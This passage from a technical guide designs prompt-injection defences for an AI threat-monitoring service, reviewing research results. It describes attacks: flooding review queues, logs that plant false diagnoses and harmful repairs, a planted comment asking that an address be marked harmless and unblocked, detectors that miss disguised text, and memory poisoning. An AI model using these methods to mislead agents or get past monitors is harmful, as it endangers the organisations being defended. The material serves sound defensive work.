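| 10 | 1% | 9.5 | 100 | 8.7% |
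| 10 | 0.1% | 9.5 | 10 | 49% |
| 100 | 1% | 95 | 99 | 49% |

The false alarms would also be spread unevenly. If the screen wrongly flags one alert in 500, the 7,000 alerts produce 14 of the 100 false alarms. The other 86 come from the 3,000 advisories, web pages and emailed reports, a false alarm rate of almost 3 per cent. Many of those would be articles about attacks on AI systems, so the service would deliver news about threats to itself more slowly than other news.

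An attacker can exploit the queue without fooling any model. If a script sends 1,000 web requests with crude commands and the screen holds 95 per cent of them, reviewers have 950 more items to read, which would take more than 47 hours. A planted report that needs careful reading could then go through with the rest.

The attacker can also get a true report held by posting an obvious injection in the comments under an article that exposes the campaign, or by putting injection text in the malware itself so that write-ups quoting the sample trigger the screen. At least one malware author has already included such text, though apparently to fool an AI analyst directly.

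Software can group held items that share a source or wording, so that an analyst judges 950 near-identical requests once. If a comment under an article is suspicious, the service should redact the comment and let the article through. Held items should stay visible in the briefing, and ordinary code can still compare the addresses in them with the logs. When the queue overflows, the service should release redacted versions or keep holding the items. If it released the full text after a time limit, an attacker could get text through by flooding the queue.

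### Keyword rules and trained classifiers

Keyword rules search for known phrases. They are fast, cost almost nothing to run and show an analyst which phrase triggered each match. But in Pandey and Bhujang's tests, direct overrides, the easiest attacks to match by keyword, failed against gpt-4o-mini anyway, so the rules mostly catch attacks that wouldn't have worked. They are still useful for counting attempts and spotting templates that attackers reuse.

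A trained classifier is a smaller model that has learned from examples of injections and ordinary text. It can recognise a reworded attack that no keyword rule covers, but it may perform badly on text unlike its training examples. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the detector tested in *Indirect Prompt Injections* cut attack success from 57.69 to 7.95 per cent, but it also cut benign utility from 83.02 to 41.49 per cent. On τ-bench, a set of longer conversational tasks, it stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 6.90 per cent of the clean tasks, down from 51.73 per cent without the detector. The 1 per cent false-alarm rate in the worked example is therefore an optimistic assumption until a team has measured the rate on its own advisories.

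A newer type of classifier, called a probe, reads a language model's internal activity. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise whether the latest tool result contained an injection. They used eight open-weight models of 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters and tested the probes on attacks, tasks and agent instructions absent from the training data. The probes achieved an AUROC between 0.934 and 0.979. AUROC is the probability that a random attacked case gets a higher score than a random clean one, so guessing would give 0.5.

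A probe on the small model Qwen3-8B also worked on records of other models' runs, so a team that buys access to a closed model could run a small open model alongside it as a detector.

These scores are of little use for predicting the queue, however. In the test data for GLM-5.2, one of the models, 24.5 per cent of the cases contained an attack, compared with 0.1 per cent in the example service. If the scores of hostile and harmless items formed two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.95 would let the service catch half of the hostile items at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. To catch 95 per cent of them, the false-alarm rate would have to rise to about 25 per cent, or almost 2,500 false alarms a day. Dong and colleagues also picked the layer with the best test score for each model, which slightly inflates the results.

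One proposal is to respond to a high probe score by inserting a short passage of reasoning about injection at the start of the model's response, without blocking anything. In difficult AgentDojo settings, this reduced attack success from 34.6 per cent to zero for Qwen3.5-27B and from 47.2 to 2.9 per cent for Qwen3-8B. A false alarm then adds only a few words of computation and takes none of an analyst's time, but the protection still depends on the model acting on the warning.

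### A filter on each side of the tool

*Indirect Prompt Injections* proposes a defence that puts a language-model filter on each side of a tool. Before the agent's arguments reach the tool, the input filter removes any data the task doesn't need. The output filter rewrites what the tool returns to leave out any injected instructions. Both filters receive the user's task, and neither needs special training. The table gives the results on AgentDojo with GPT-4o.

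| Defence | Attack success | Utility under attack | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.69% | 50.01% | 83.02% |
| Trained detector | 7.95% | 21.14% | 41.49% |
| Input filter | 18.15% | 50.03% | 70.01% |
| Output filter | 0.00% | 69.15% | 74.09% |
| Both filters | 0.00% | 58.59% | 58.41% |

The input filter checks a tool call only after the agent has read and followed the planted text, so it can't stop every attack. The researchers found that it mainly helps against attempts to steal personal or other data that the task doesn't need. If the call itself is harmful, such as one that lifts a block, there may be nothing for the filter to remove.

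The input filter also damages legitimate calls. When given a list of four hotel names to check before a price search, it replaced them with four famous hotels that weren't on the list, including the Ritz in Paris. A log search changed in this way would look up the wrong address and find nothing suspicious. On AgentDojo, adding the input filter to the output filter did not improve security and lowered benign utility by almost 16 points, so the example service should use only the output filter.

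The zero for the output filter comes from attacks with fixed wording, and attackers who adapt to the filter do get past it. The loss of benign utility is either 9 or 15 points, because the paper's main results give a utility of 74.09 per cent with the filter and its detailed tables give 67.68 per cent. The researchers examined nine tasks on which the agent repeatedly did worse with the filter, and attributed seven to the agent's own mistakes and two to the filter's cuts. With no attack present, the benchmark took 1,697 seconds to run with the filter and 511 without it, partly because the filter writes out every result again.

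On Agent Security Bench, another set of simulated tool tasks, the output filter reduced the attack success rate from 67.50 per cent with no defence to 16.33 per cent. The researchers attribute the remaining successes to several "attack tools" in the benchmark that do harmless things or return harmless-looking text. The filter deliberately leaves such text alone, but the benchmark counts any use of those tools as a successful attack. This is a fair objection to the score, but it also shows a real limit of the filter, which can't remove a harmful suggestion that looks like ordinary content.

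Rewriting creates a further risk in monitoring, because one wrong digit in an address makes the evidence useless. Ordinary software can check that every address, file fingerprint, date and sentence in the filter's output also appears in the original. The sentence check would have caught the translated Braille.

### Marking untrusted text

Spotlighting takes less compute. It leaves the text in place and marks it, in these benchmarks with delimiters like those described earlier. On AgentDojo, it increased the average number of input tokens by only about 4 per cent.

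The effect of marking retrieved text varies widely. In the main AgentDojo test, attack success with GPT-4o fell from 57.69 to 41.65 per cent, and benign utility fell from 83.02 to 71.66 per cent. The detailed results in *Indirect Prompt Injections* cover a different attack. Marking almost halved that attack's success rate with GPT-4o, from 34.2 to 19.0 per cent, but made hardly any difference with Llama 3.3 70B, and with Qwen3-32B the rate rose from 38.4 to 41.1 per cent. On Agent Security Bench, the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o rose from 67.5 to 73.6 per cent with marking.

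Ye and colleagues found that a passage's style can override its role tag, which suggests why marking retrieved text can fail. Marking adds little overhead, so it may still be worth using if a test on the service's own model shows a benefit, but no other control should depend on it.

### Logs that misled operations agents

The methods described so far look for text that resembles an instruction. *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) reports attacks on agents in which the text resembled an answer. AIOps means using AI to run IT systems. When something breaks, an agent reads the telemetry (logs, performance figures and records of requests), works out the cause and proposes or carries out a repair.

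The attacker in the study had no password and knew nothing about the agent. An automated tool explored the application's public pages, then sent faulty requests containing text that gave a plausible cause for the resulting errors and recommended a harmful repair. The application logged the errors along with parts of the requests, as well-designed software should. The burst of errors could also set off the alert that started the agent's investigation. The agent then read the logs and adopted the planted diagnosis.

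The researchers tested three applications (a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking service), two agent designs, two models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) and three harmful repairs: installing software from the attacker's source, going back to a version with known flaws, and weakening a security setting. They ran each combination five times, for a total of 180 trials. The attack succeeded in 90 per cent of trials, meaning that the agent's proposed repair matched the attacker's. Another model judged whether the repairs matched, and the researchers found no errors in the 20 verdicts they checked by hand.

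The attack succeeded 84 per cent of the time against GPT-4.1 and 96 per cent against GPT-4o, so current models would probably resist it better still. It also worked in 11 of 15 further runs in which no alert had gone off and the agent was looking for problems. It was least effective against the hotel service, which recorded only web addresses from the attacker's requests. The encoding of those addresses garbled the planted text, and the agents often ignored it. A screen that decoded such fields and passed the result on would have made the text readable again and helped the attack.

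The researchers tested ordinary injections by putting ten standard override phrases in front of the same harmful recommendations. None worked, even in the setting that had been easiest to attack, and the agent recognised the text as malicious in more than half of these runs.

By contrast, the detectors Prompt Shields, from Microsoft, and Prompt Guard 2, from Meta, missed all of the disguised recommendations, and DataSentinel, an academic detector, caught 15 per cent. None of the three flagged a harmless line. In the example service, Prompt Shields and Prompt Guard 2 would let every attack of this kind through and leave the reviewers' queue empty.

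The agents also made the false diagnosis more convincing. In one case, the agent looked up the web server's exact version, which the planted text hadn't mentioned, and added it to its explanation. An analyst checking the proposal would have seen an accurate internal detail and had more reason to trust the rest.

### Removing strangers' words from logs

Pasquini and colleagues built a defence called AIOpsShield that removes everything an outsider could have written, without trying to recognise attacks.

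1. Before the agent goes into service, software explores the application and sends requests with a harmless marker in every field it can change. It then searches the telemetry for the marker. Any field where the marker turns up is one that outsiders can write to.
2. A language model writes a pattern for each affected type of log entry, which splits the entry into labelled parts. Software tests the patterns on random strings and sends failures back for correction. The researchers also recommend a check by hand. Data with a strict format, such as JSON, doesn't need a written pattern.
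3. While the agent is working, software matches each entry against the patterns and replaces the outsiders' text with a placeholder such as "User#12". The same text always gets the same placeholder.

The agent learns that a login failed for User#12 but never sees what the visitor typed in the username field, so it doesn't matter how persuasive that text was. The original log stays intact for human analysts.

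The set-up produced 84 patterns for the social network, 12 for the hotel service and 132 for the shop. When the researchers repeated their attacks, none succeeded. This was to be expected, because the set-up and the attacks used the same software to explore and send requests, so the set-up had already found the routes that the attacks would use. Any field that the set-up missed would remain open to attack. The researchers argue that defenders have the advantage because they know their own source code and can add pages that the software overlooks. The defence does not cover other inputs, such as a malicious tool.

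AIOpsShield hardly affected legitimate work. An agent using GPT-4.1 attempted 12 fault-finding tasks three times each, and succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 of 36 with it. But these tasks involved faults such as a wrongly set port or a missing database user, which have nothing to do with text written by visitors. In a security investigation, that text is often the evidence. For example, a database injection appears in the requested web address, and data smuggled out through DNS appears in the names a machine looks up. Pasquini and colleagues expect their attack to work on AI-run security centres too, but they tested neither the attack nor the defence there.

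The example service can keep some of this evidence by having ordinary software describe the text it removes. When the software replaces a web address, the placeholder could come with the address's length, the name of any known attack pattern it matches and the number of other entries that contain it. Because the same text always gets the same placeholder, the correlator can still detect that someone tried one username from 500 IP addresses. The service should replace such text in log-search results as well as in new alerts. Planted web requests would then no longer fill the review queue.

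This works for logs because the organisation's own software writes the structure of each entry, so a program can locate where untrusted text begins and ends. A threat report has no such boundaries. Its author wrote both the facts the service needs and any instructions, so removing all untrusted text would remove the whole report. Pasquini and colleagues make the same point about web content in general.

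The 7,000 alerts can therefore go through replacement, while the 1,500 advisories, 1,000 web pages and 500 emailed reports still need screening. At the false-alarm rates assumed earlier, removing alerts from the queue prevents only 14 of the 100 false alarms, but it also stops attackers from using alerts, the easiest way to flood the queue. The reports mailbox then becomes the easiest way to do so, and the service should therefore limit how many items from one sender can wait for review.

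## Passing on facts from untrusted text without passing on its instructions

Screening will miss some of the instructions planted in the 3,000 advisories, web pages and emailed reports that reach the example service each day. A model still has to read these documents, and the facts it finds have to reach agents that can search logs and propose blocks. In the redrawn service, that model is the extractor, which has no tools, so an attacker who manipulates it can affect the rest of the service only through its answer.

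### The dual-model pattern

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed a way to control that answer. It is the dual LLM pattern listed earlier, in which a privileged model has the tools and a quarantined model reads the untrusted text. The designer assumes that an attacker may control the quarantined model at any moment, so ordinary software, the controller, handles everything that passes between the two. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the work goes like this:

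1. The privileged model asks for the email. The controller fetches it and stores it under a name, such as VAR1.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1. The controller puts the email's text into the quarantined model's prompt.
3. The controller stores the result as VAR2 and tells the privileged model only that the summary is ready.
4. The privileged model asks the controller to show VAR2 to the user.

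An instruction hidden in the email can corrupt the summary, but it never enters the context of the model that can delete the mailbox. Willison lets the privileged model see the quarantined model's output only if software can verify it, for example as one category from a fixed list.

Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model defeats the protection. Users also remain exposed, because an attacker can plant a passage that causes the summary to include a request to paste encoded data into the attacker's website. Staff who read the daily briefing face the same risk.

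### One threat report, field by field

Suppose the web collector fetches a blog post dated 28 September 2026 from a small security company. The company reports that a password-stealing program contacts 203.0.113.45 every ten minutes. It describes how victims get infected, recommends some log searches and says it is fairly sure of its findings. Somebody has added a comment, worded as guidance for whoever processes the page, asking them to record 198.51.100.7 as harmless and lift any block on it.

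The screen misses the comment, so the extractor reads it along with the rest. But the extractor can only fill in a form.

| Field | Permitted values | Who fills it in | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | One internet address, domain or file fingerprint | Extractor | Correct format, and the same characters appear in the page |
| Type | Command server, malware download, phishing site or scanner | Extractor | On the list |
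| Date | A day in the last 90 days | Extractor | A real date, no later than today |
| Source | The page's entry in the holding store | Software | None needed |
| Confidence | Low, medium or high | Extractor | On the list |

The validated record is short:

```
indicator:   203.0.113.45
type:        command server
date:        2026-09-28
source:      web page 4417
confidence:  medium
```

Software discards everything else, including the account of the infection, the recommended searches, the company's reasoning and the comment. The original stays in the holding store, where an analyst can read it.

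Even if the extractor followed the comment's instructions completely, it couldn't record the result, because the form has no value for "harmless" and no field for an action. At worst, it could report the attacker's own address as hostile. The same restrictions prevent the service from processing honest corrections, such as a vendor's notice that an earlier listing was a mistake, so an analyst has to handle those.

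The form also loses important context. If the blog post warned that 203.0.113.45 also hosts hundreds of innocent websites, whoever approves a block wouldn't see that in the record. A yes-or-no field for shared hosting would fix that. But each extra field gives an attacker something else to falsify, so the form should include only fields that a later decision uses.

When a record fails a check, software should reject it and keep the original for a person to review. Asking another model to repair the record would expose that model to the same text. The confidence field can help an analyst decide what to read first, but it shouldn't count as evidence, because someone writing a false report can claim to be certain.

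### Why a summary field reopens the channel

A sixth field for a two-sentence summary could let planted instructions bypass the checks on the other five. An extractor under an attacker's influence can write the instruction into the summary, and the correlator would then treat it as a message from a trusted agent. Developers will be tempted to add the field anyway, because some background would help the correlator investigate.

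*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) ranks outputs by how much information they can carry. A yes-or-no answer carries the least, a choice from a fixed list carries more, and free text has no limit. In the record above, the address holds 32 bits, the date about 6.5, the type 2 and the confidence level 1.6, for a total of about 42 bits, or enough for six characters. A 500-character summary could hold almost 3,300 bits, enough for a paragraph of instructions.

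A domain name can be up to 253 characters long, and an attacker can register one whose parts read as an English command. The correlator should therefore receive a placeholder such as "domain 12", which software replaces with the real name just before the log search runs. File names and web addresses need placeholders too.

Staff can still receive summaries. The extractor writes each summary, and software stores it under a placeholder. The reporter decides where the placeholder goes in the briefing without reading the summary. Software then replaces the placeholder with the summary, showing the source's name beside it and leaving out live links.

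A strict format limits what a planted passage can convey to other agents, but the extractor can still misread the text. In the tests on security logs, outputs in a fixed format still contained wrong verdicts.

### Labels and how they combine

A system that combines facts from untrusted pages with facts from the organisation's own records has to track where each fact came from. Provenance labels do this, provided that software attaches and updates them. A common system of labels, described in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), has two for integrity, T (trusted) and U (untrusted), and two for confidentiality, public and secret.

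A value that depends on several inputs takes the least trusted of their integrity labels and the most secret of their confidentiality labels. Computer scientists write this combination, called the join, as ⊔:

```
label(result) = label(input 1) ⊔ label(input 2) ⊔ ... ⊔ label(input n)

T ⊔ T = T                   public ⊔ public = public
T ⊔ U = U                   public ⊔ secret = secret
U ⊔ U = U                   secret ⊔ secret = secret
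```

Costa and colleagues describe more detailed labels that list everyone who could have written a document and everyone who may read it. When a note combines two documents, its label lists as possible writers everyone who could have written either one, since any of them could have influenced the note. It lists as readers only the people who may read both documents.

Everything in a model's context counts as an input to its answer, because software can't tell which passages influenced the answer. The strictest rule allows a consequential call only if the choice of tool and all the arguments are labeled T. A finer rule sets a requirement for each argument.

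| Tool argument | Required label |
|---|---|
| Address in a log search | Any |
| Text of the briefing | Any, with the source shown |
| Address of a page to fetch | Public, and on the staff's list of sites |
| Address in a blocking rule | T |
| "Add" or "lift" in a blocking rule | T |

Here is how the rules apply to a request to block 203.0.113.45.

1. The web page gets the labels U and public, because outsiders wrote it and anyone can read it.
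2. The record inherits both labels, since the extractor worked from the page.
3. The correlator searches the logs for the address. The organisation's own firewall wrote the connection times that come back, but a stranger chose the search term, so the result is U. It is also secret.
4. The correlator writes a note that an internal machine contacted the reported address. The note is U and secret, which means that no part of it may go into a web request.
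5. The responder proposes a block and fills in the address from the note.
6. The tool firewall finds a U value where the rule requires T. It holds the call and queues it for an analyst.
7. The analyst approves. Software relabels that one address T, for that one call, and the block goes through.

Specialists call the last step endorsement. Without it, the service could never act on outside reports, the same problem described earlier for origin checks on arguments. A request to lift a block fails earlier, because no record contains the word "lift", so it can only have come from staff or a malfunctioning model.

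The labels are only as accurate as the developer's inventory of inputs. If a developer labels a whole alert T (trusted), every later rule will treat the user-agent string inside it as trusted too, even though a stranger supplied it.

### FIDES

Under the join rule, once an agent reads one untrusted page, every later call it proposes is untrusted too, so it can't finish any task that ends in a consequential action. FIDES, a system that Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, keeps such pages out of the planning model's context.

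When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares the label of each part with the label of the context. If adding a part would make the context less trusted or more secret, FIDES stores it as a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model can still read the other parts, so it gets more information than in Willison's version, which hides every result.

The planning model can pass a variable to a tool without reading it. If it needs information about the contents, it can query an isolated model that has no tools, but it must specify the form of the answer in advance. Software forces the isolated model's output into that form and stores it as a new variable, labeled with its type and origin. The planning model can also read a variable directly, but its context then takes on the variable's label.

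To summarise three emails and send the result to a colleague, the planning model fetches the emails, has the isolated model write the summary, and passes the variable containing the summary to the messaging tool. The emails can influence the message but not the choice of tool or the recipient.

A policy engine checks the labels before each call. It applies two basic rules: a consequential call must be trusted, and data may leave only through a channel whose recipients are all allowed to read it. Costa and colleagues prove that the label tracking can prevent secrets from passing directly into anything an attacker can read. The proof doesn't cover what an attacker can infer from the choice and order of tool calls, from timing or from message length. Preventing those leaks would require forbidding almost every outgoing call after an agent has read a secret, which the researchers considered too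 restrictive.

On AgentDojo, FIDES stopped every injection when suitable policies were in force. It also completed more tasks on average than a basic planner under policy enforcement, 8 per cent more with GPT-4o and 16 per cent more with OpenAI's reasoning model o1. With the policy checks switched off, hiding and revealing data reduced utility by 6.3 per cent compared with the basic planner, and practical injections worked against all the planners, including FIDES. The policies therefore provide the protection, while the variables help the agent complete tasks under them. The benchmark's attacks don't adapt to the defence, but an attacker can't change a label by rewording an attack.

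### CaMeL

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out a flaw in the dual-model pattern. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and both Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the steps without seeing the notes. The quarantined model reads them and returns an email address. If someone has tampered with the notes, it returns the attacker's address, and the assistant follows its plan but sends the document to the attacker.

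Their answer, CaMeL, adds tags to the pattern. As Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, the privileged model turns the request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. A purpose-built interpreter runs the program line by line and records which values each variable came from. Every variable carries tags, which the designers call capabilities, showing its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these tags against a policy. For instance, the policy may require an email's recipient to be trusted. If the address came from the notes and the user's policy doesn't already trust it, the system asks the user before sending the email.

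The quarantined model can be small and cheap, since pulling a date out of a page is easier than writing a program. It can also run on the organisation's own machines, which keeps the documents away from the company that supplies the privileged model. These advantages make open-weight models more attractive as readers for the example service, despite their poor resistance to injection. A hijacked reader couldn't call a tool, though it could still falsify records.

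CaMeL's designers say it effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark, but that prompt injection remains unsolved. Someone has to write and maintain its policies, and frequent approval requests tire users. CaMeL's program is also a fixed plan, as brittle as any other, whereas FIDES plans one step at a time and can change its plan after a failed search.

Neither design lets a language model keep track of the labels. Xiang and colleagues describe another system, AgentArmor, in which a model reads the raw text and judges how data has flowed through the agent, so an attacker can aim the planted text at that model. They also mention that placeholders have a drawback, because in a defence called PFI the agent sometimes struggled to act on results it couldn't read.

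Microsoft has published a tutorial with code for FIDES. A team that prefers an existing agent framework should check whether software assigns the labels, whether the labels survive when one agent passes a value to another, and whether a check outside the model can refuse a call because of them. A framework that only writes "untrusted" beside the text in the prompt is marking the text, and marking performed poorly when measured.

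### What the formal proof adds

Dongol's earlier proof concerned leaks, while *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) is about what an attacker can make an agent do. It again compares the agent with a twin that runs the same plan but never obeys planted text. An agent has relative integrity if any actions an attacker can cause are actions the twin could also take, given the same trusted inputs and some untrusted text.

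Dongol's example is an agent told to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. If the invoice contains an instruction to make Mallory the payee and the agent obeys, relative integrity still holds, because Mallory could have achieved the same result by writing her name in the payee field. Obeying an instruction to pay Mallory an extra £1,000 would violate it, because the twin only ever makes one payment. The property therefore rules out new actions but not false facts, and a well-designed reader agent offers about the same protection.

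Without labels, the dual-model agent in Dongol's catalogue has relative integrity but still leaks private data. An injection makes the quarantined model copy the user's private notes into an answer that the plan was already going to send. Labels fix the leak by blocking any outgoing answer computed from secrets, but they also block the legitimate reply.

In a less obvious case, a support desk's agent holds a customer's credential and order details and receives an email from someone claiming to be that customer. The agent gives the email and the credential to a quarantined model, which checks whether they match. If the model returns "yes", the agent sends the order details. An attacker who doesn't know the credential can get those details by writing in the email that the check has already succeeded, which leads the model to return "yes".

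This attack passes both of the simpler tests. An honest customer would get the same reply, so the attack causes no new action. The twin also reveals whether a guessed credential is right, so an attacker could in principle learn the same secret from it. But one email to the real agent works for every customer, while an email to the twin works only if it contains that customer's credential. The design therefore fails Dongol's stricter property, relative robustness, which requires a single run of the twin to account for both the leak and the action. The proof shows that the support desk has this property exactly when the model never accepts one email for two different valid credentials.

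Recorded games suggest that real models make this mistake. In Tensor Trust, an online game, players protect an account by telling a model to grant access only to someone with the right code. One 18-character input opened 43 accounts that used 36 different codes. Dongol selected those accounts because the input worked on them, so they don't show how common the weakness is.

The fix is for the quarantined model to extract the credential from the email and for ordinary code to compare it with the stored one. This matters for FIDES too, where a policy may accept a yes-or-no answer from untrusted text on the grounds that it carries only one bit, because one bit was enough for the attacker at the support desk. In the example service, the extractor should extract the change number and let code look it up, rather than decide for itself whether a report matches an approved change.

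Dongol applies the same properties to enclaves, protected areas of a processor whose programs must work alongside an untrusted host computer. In one example, an enclave looks up a key in its own table, and software outside the enclave suggests which row to try. If the enclave uses the suggestion unchecked, the host can make it return the value for a different key. If it first checks that the row holds the right key, and searches the table itself when it doesn't, no suggestion can change the answer. A reader agent's output should be checked in the same way wherever the organisation has its own record to compare it with.

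The proof assistant Isabelle/HOL checked all of these results except the replay of the game, which a script checked. But the general theorem, which covers agents whose monitor refuses injected tool calls, doesn't extend to dual-model agents. Refusing injected calls doesn't stop a false answer from reaching a call that the plan makes anyway, so Dongol had to write a separate proof for each dual-model agent. A team that builds its own version can use the design lessons from this work, but the proofs don't cover that version.

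### Well-formed and false

None of this stops someone from publishing a false report. If a blog post falsely accuses a business partner's address, its record passes every check in the table, so the service also needs a way to judge whether a report is true.

Jia, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *AuthRank*, judge a report by its connections to others, much as Google's PageRank algorithm ranks web pages by the links that point to them. A language model compares pairs of documents on similar subjects and scores from 0 to 1 how far the later one continues the earlier. That score becomes the weight of a link from the later document to the earlier one. For a collection of n documents, the basic score of document d is:

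```
score(d) = 0.15/n + 0.85 × sum, over every document e that links to d, of
           score(e) × weight(e to d) / total weight of e's links
```

The score then declines with the document's age, and AuthRank adds a bonus based on how well the authors' earlier documents scored. When someone asks a question, the system finds twice as many relevant passages as it needs, keeps the highest-scoring half and shows those scores to the model that answers.

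AuthRank improved accuracy by about 10 to 15 per cent in most cases on a standard set of questions, each with one to five false documents planted. Jia and colleagues also tried five questions about known hacking groups, using about 300 excerpts from threat reports and news, with ten false passages per question. The model answered four correctly and declined to answer the fifth, for which the search had found only false passages. In another test, a false blog post published before the attack began described the attacker's new domain as harmless. The model repeated this claim without AuthRank, but replied that it didn't know when AuthRank was used.

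Six questions are enough to demonstrate the method but too few to measure how well it works, and the attacker in these tests knew nothing about the scoring. The method also penalises true reports that are new, because nothing links to them yet. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this but didn't measure how often it happens. This is a serious drawback for a monitoring service, since the first report of a new attack is often the most useful one.

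A true report can also have false material mixed in. Jin and Shin (2026), in *ARBITRA*, tested extraction under those conditions. Their system identifies which attack techniques from the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue a report describes. Three models read the whole report. One must quote a phrase as evidence, another must rule out a similar technique, and the third reconstructs the order of events. ARBITRA accepts any technique that all three propose. For each of the others, the models write arguments for and against it, another model scores the arguments, and ARBITRA accepts the technique if the combined score is at least 0.5.

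Jin and Shin altered 31 reports in three ways: inserting plausible but false statements, mixing in sentences from other reports, and rewording passages to disguise the techniques. The table compares ARBITRA with GPT-5.5 and with a single small model trained on the same kind of report. Precision is the share of extracted techniques that were correct, and recall is the share of correct techniques the system found.

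| Reports | ARBITRA, precision / recall | GPT-5.5 | Single trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 72.2% / 63.5% | 33.5% / 56.1% | 67.6% / 53.0% |
| False statements added | 66.2% / 57.6% | 26.6% / 51.2% | 60.0% / 55.7% |
| Other reports mixed in | 65.7% / 55.1% | 27.8% / 50.4% | 59.6% / 53.3% |
| Techniques disguised | 69.6% / 54.5% | 32.0% / 51.1% | 65.5% / 51.0% |

Averaged over the three alterations, ARBITRA lost 7.0 per cent of its precision, the single trained model lost 8.7 per cent and GPT-5.5 lost 14.0 per cent. Most of ARBITRA's advantage over GPT-5.5 therefore seems to come from training on such reports, with the arguments adding a little more. On a second set of reports, which included many names absent from the training data, GPT-5.5 found far more of the correct answers, with a recall of 74.3 per cent against 47.7 per cent.

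ARBITRA took a median of 146 seconds per report, compared with 41 for GPT-5.5, but ARBITRA's output cost less, at about 2 cents per report against 8. Processing all 3,000 of the example service's daily documents would cost about $64 in output and need six copies running in parallel. ARBITRA checks whether the text of a report supports a technique, not whether the report is true, so a wholly invented report with convincing detail would pass.

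### A corroboration rule

The example service can require more than one source before it proposes a block.

```
propose a block on an address if
    it belongs to no customer or partner, and either
        three independent origins named it in the last 30 days, or
        one origin named it, and a detection rule written by staff
        has flagged traffic to it
otherwise
    search the logs for it and keep the record
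```

Ordinary traffic to an address can't count as confirmation of a report about it, because staff exchange data with partners all day and a false report about a partner would then seem confirmed. An analyst decides how to handle any accusation against a customer or partner.

The rule counts origins rather than documents because reports copy each other. Suppose a false blog post names an address. Two news sites rewrite the post, a threat feed picks up the address from one of them, and four smaller feeds copy that feed. A program that counts documents would find eight sources, even though all eight trace back to one post.

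AuthRank could make this worse because it raises a document's score when later documents continue it, and a rewritten news story continues the original almost by definition. Jia and colleagues didn't test copied reports, but they list deliberately manufactured authority among the attacks they have yet to study.

To count origins, software can follow each report's citations back to the earliest report and merge reports that share an owner, long passages of text or the same list of addresses in the same order. An unusual mistake shared by two reports is also good evidence of copying. A sharing group should count once, even if several members post the same address, unless staff have confirmed that members saw it on their own networks. The software should count only sources on a list that staff maintain.

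Matching reports by campaign name would instead miss reports that belong together. Jin and Shin note that security companies gave the 2020 SolarWinds attack at least four names, including NOBELIUM and Dark Halo, before they agreed that it was one campaign. A program that relied on names would have treated reports that confirmed each other as accounts of separate events. Addresses and file fingerprints are safer to match on.

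The rule delays some correct blocks. If a single reliable company discovers a new command server and no detection rule has flagged traffic to it, the service waits, though it still searches the logs and tells staff what it finds. An organisation could accept a single report from the few sources it trusts most, such as a national cybersecurity agency. It would then rely on the security of those sources, because an attacker who broke into one could send the analyst a false address with a single report.

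## Separating the agents' memories

A false fact that passes every check may do little harm if the service deletes it when the task ends. The undefended example service keeps it, so the note that got a block lifted could do so again a week later. The damage depends on how long the service keeps such a note and which agents load it.

### Three kinds of memory

An agent's working context is everything in its context window. It lasts for only one task, but the model rereads all of it before each step. Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTSYS*, measured how this helps an attacker in AgentDojo tasks with no defence. In tasks that took four tool calls, attacks succeeded 61 per cent of the time when they arrived in the first result, 15 per cent in the second, 6 per cent in the third and zero in the fourth. The comparison combines different tasks, so rereading may not explain the whole gap.

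The second kind is the notes an agent keeps between tasks. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on such notes, describes them with two formulas:

```
notes after session t:      M(t) = U( M(t−1), record of session t )
notes loaded in session t:  c(t) = ρ( M(t−1), task t )
```

An attacker may add text to a single tool result in one session and then do nothing more. If the system saves that text in its notes, it can retrieve it for a later task that looks related, even if the original web page no longer exists. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes a web agent that saved instructions from one manipulated product page and later recalled them on other websites.

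Some agents load their saved notes even when the current task is unrelated to them. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) compares two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, and finds Hermes more vulnerable to every class of attack tested. Hermes copies its saved notes into the system prompt at the start of each session, so any text an attacker has planted in them appears among the operator's standing instructions.

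The third kind is a store that several agents share. An entry in it can affect an agent that never read the planted text and never exchanged a message with the agent that did. *MAPLE-Guard* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls this connection a memory link. G-Safeguard blocks a compromised agent's messages, but this does not remove the notes the agent has already written.

Planted entries also become harder to recognise over time, as a model summarises them in its own words. *MemLineage* (2026) points out that a content filter can't distinguish such a summary from a summary of legitimate text unless the system also recorded what the model was reading when it wrote it.

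### What memory attacks have achieved

The early research assumed a powerful attacker. *AgentPoison* (2024) used an optimisation program to find a trigger phrase that makes an agent retrieve the attacker's records. The attacker had to write those records directly into the agent's memory, and the trigger had to appear in a later request. Few outsiders could write to a monitoring service's memory or insert a phrase into its requests.

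*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack, MINJA, that removes both requirements. The attacker is an ordinary user of an agent that keeps one memory for all its users. The attacker asks normal questions and adds false reasoning, for example that one patient's data is now under another patient's number. The agent repeats the reasoning in its answer and stores the exchange. The attacker then asks again with less of the added text each time, until the stored record looks like a normal question with a wrong answer. When another user asks about that patient, the agent retrieves the record as an example to follow.

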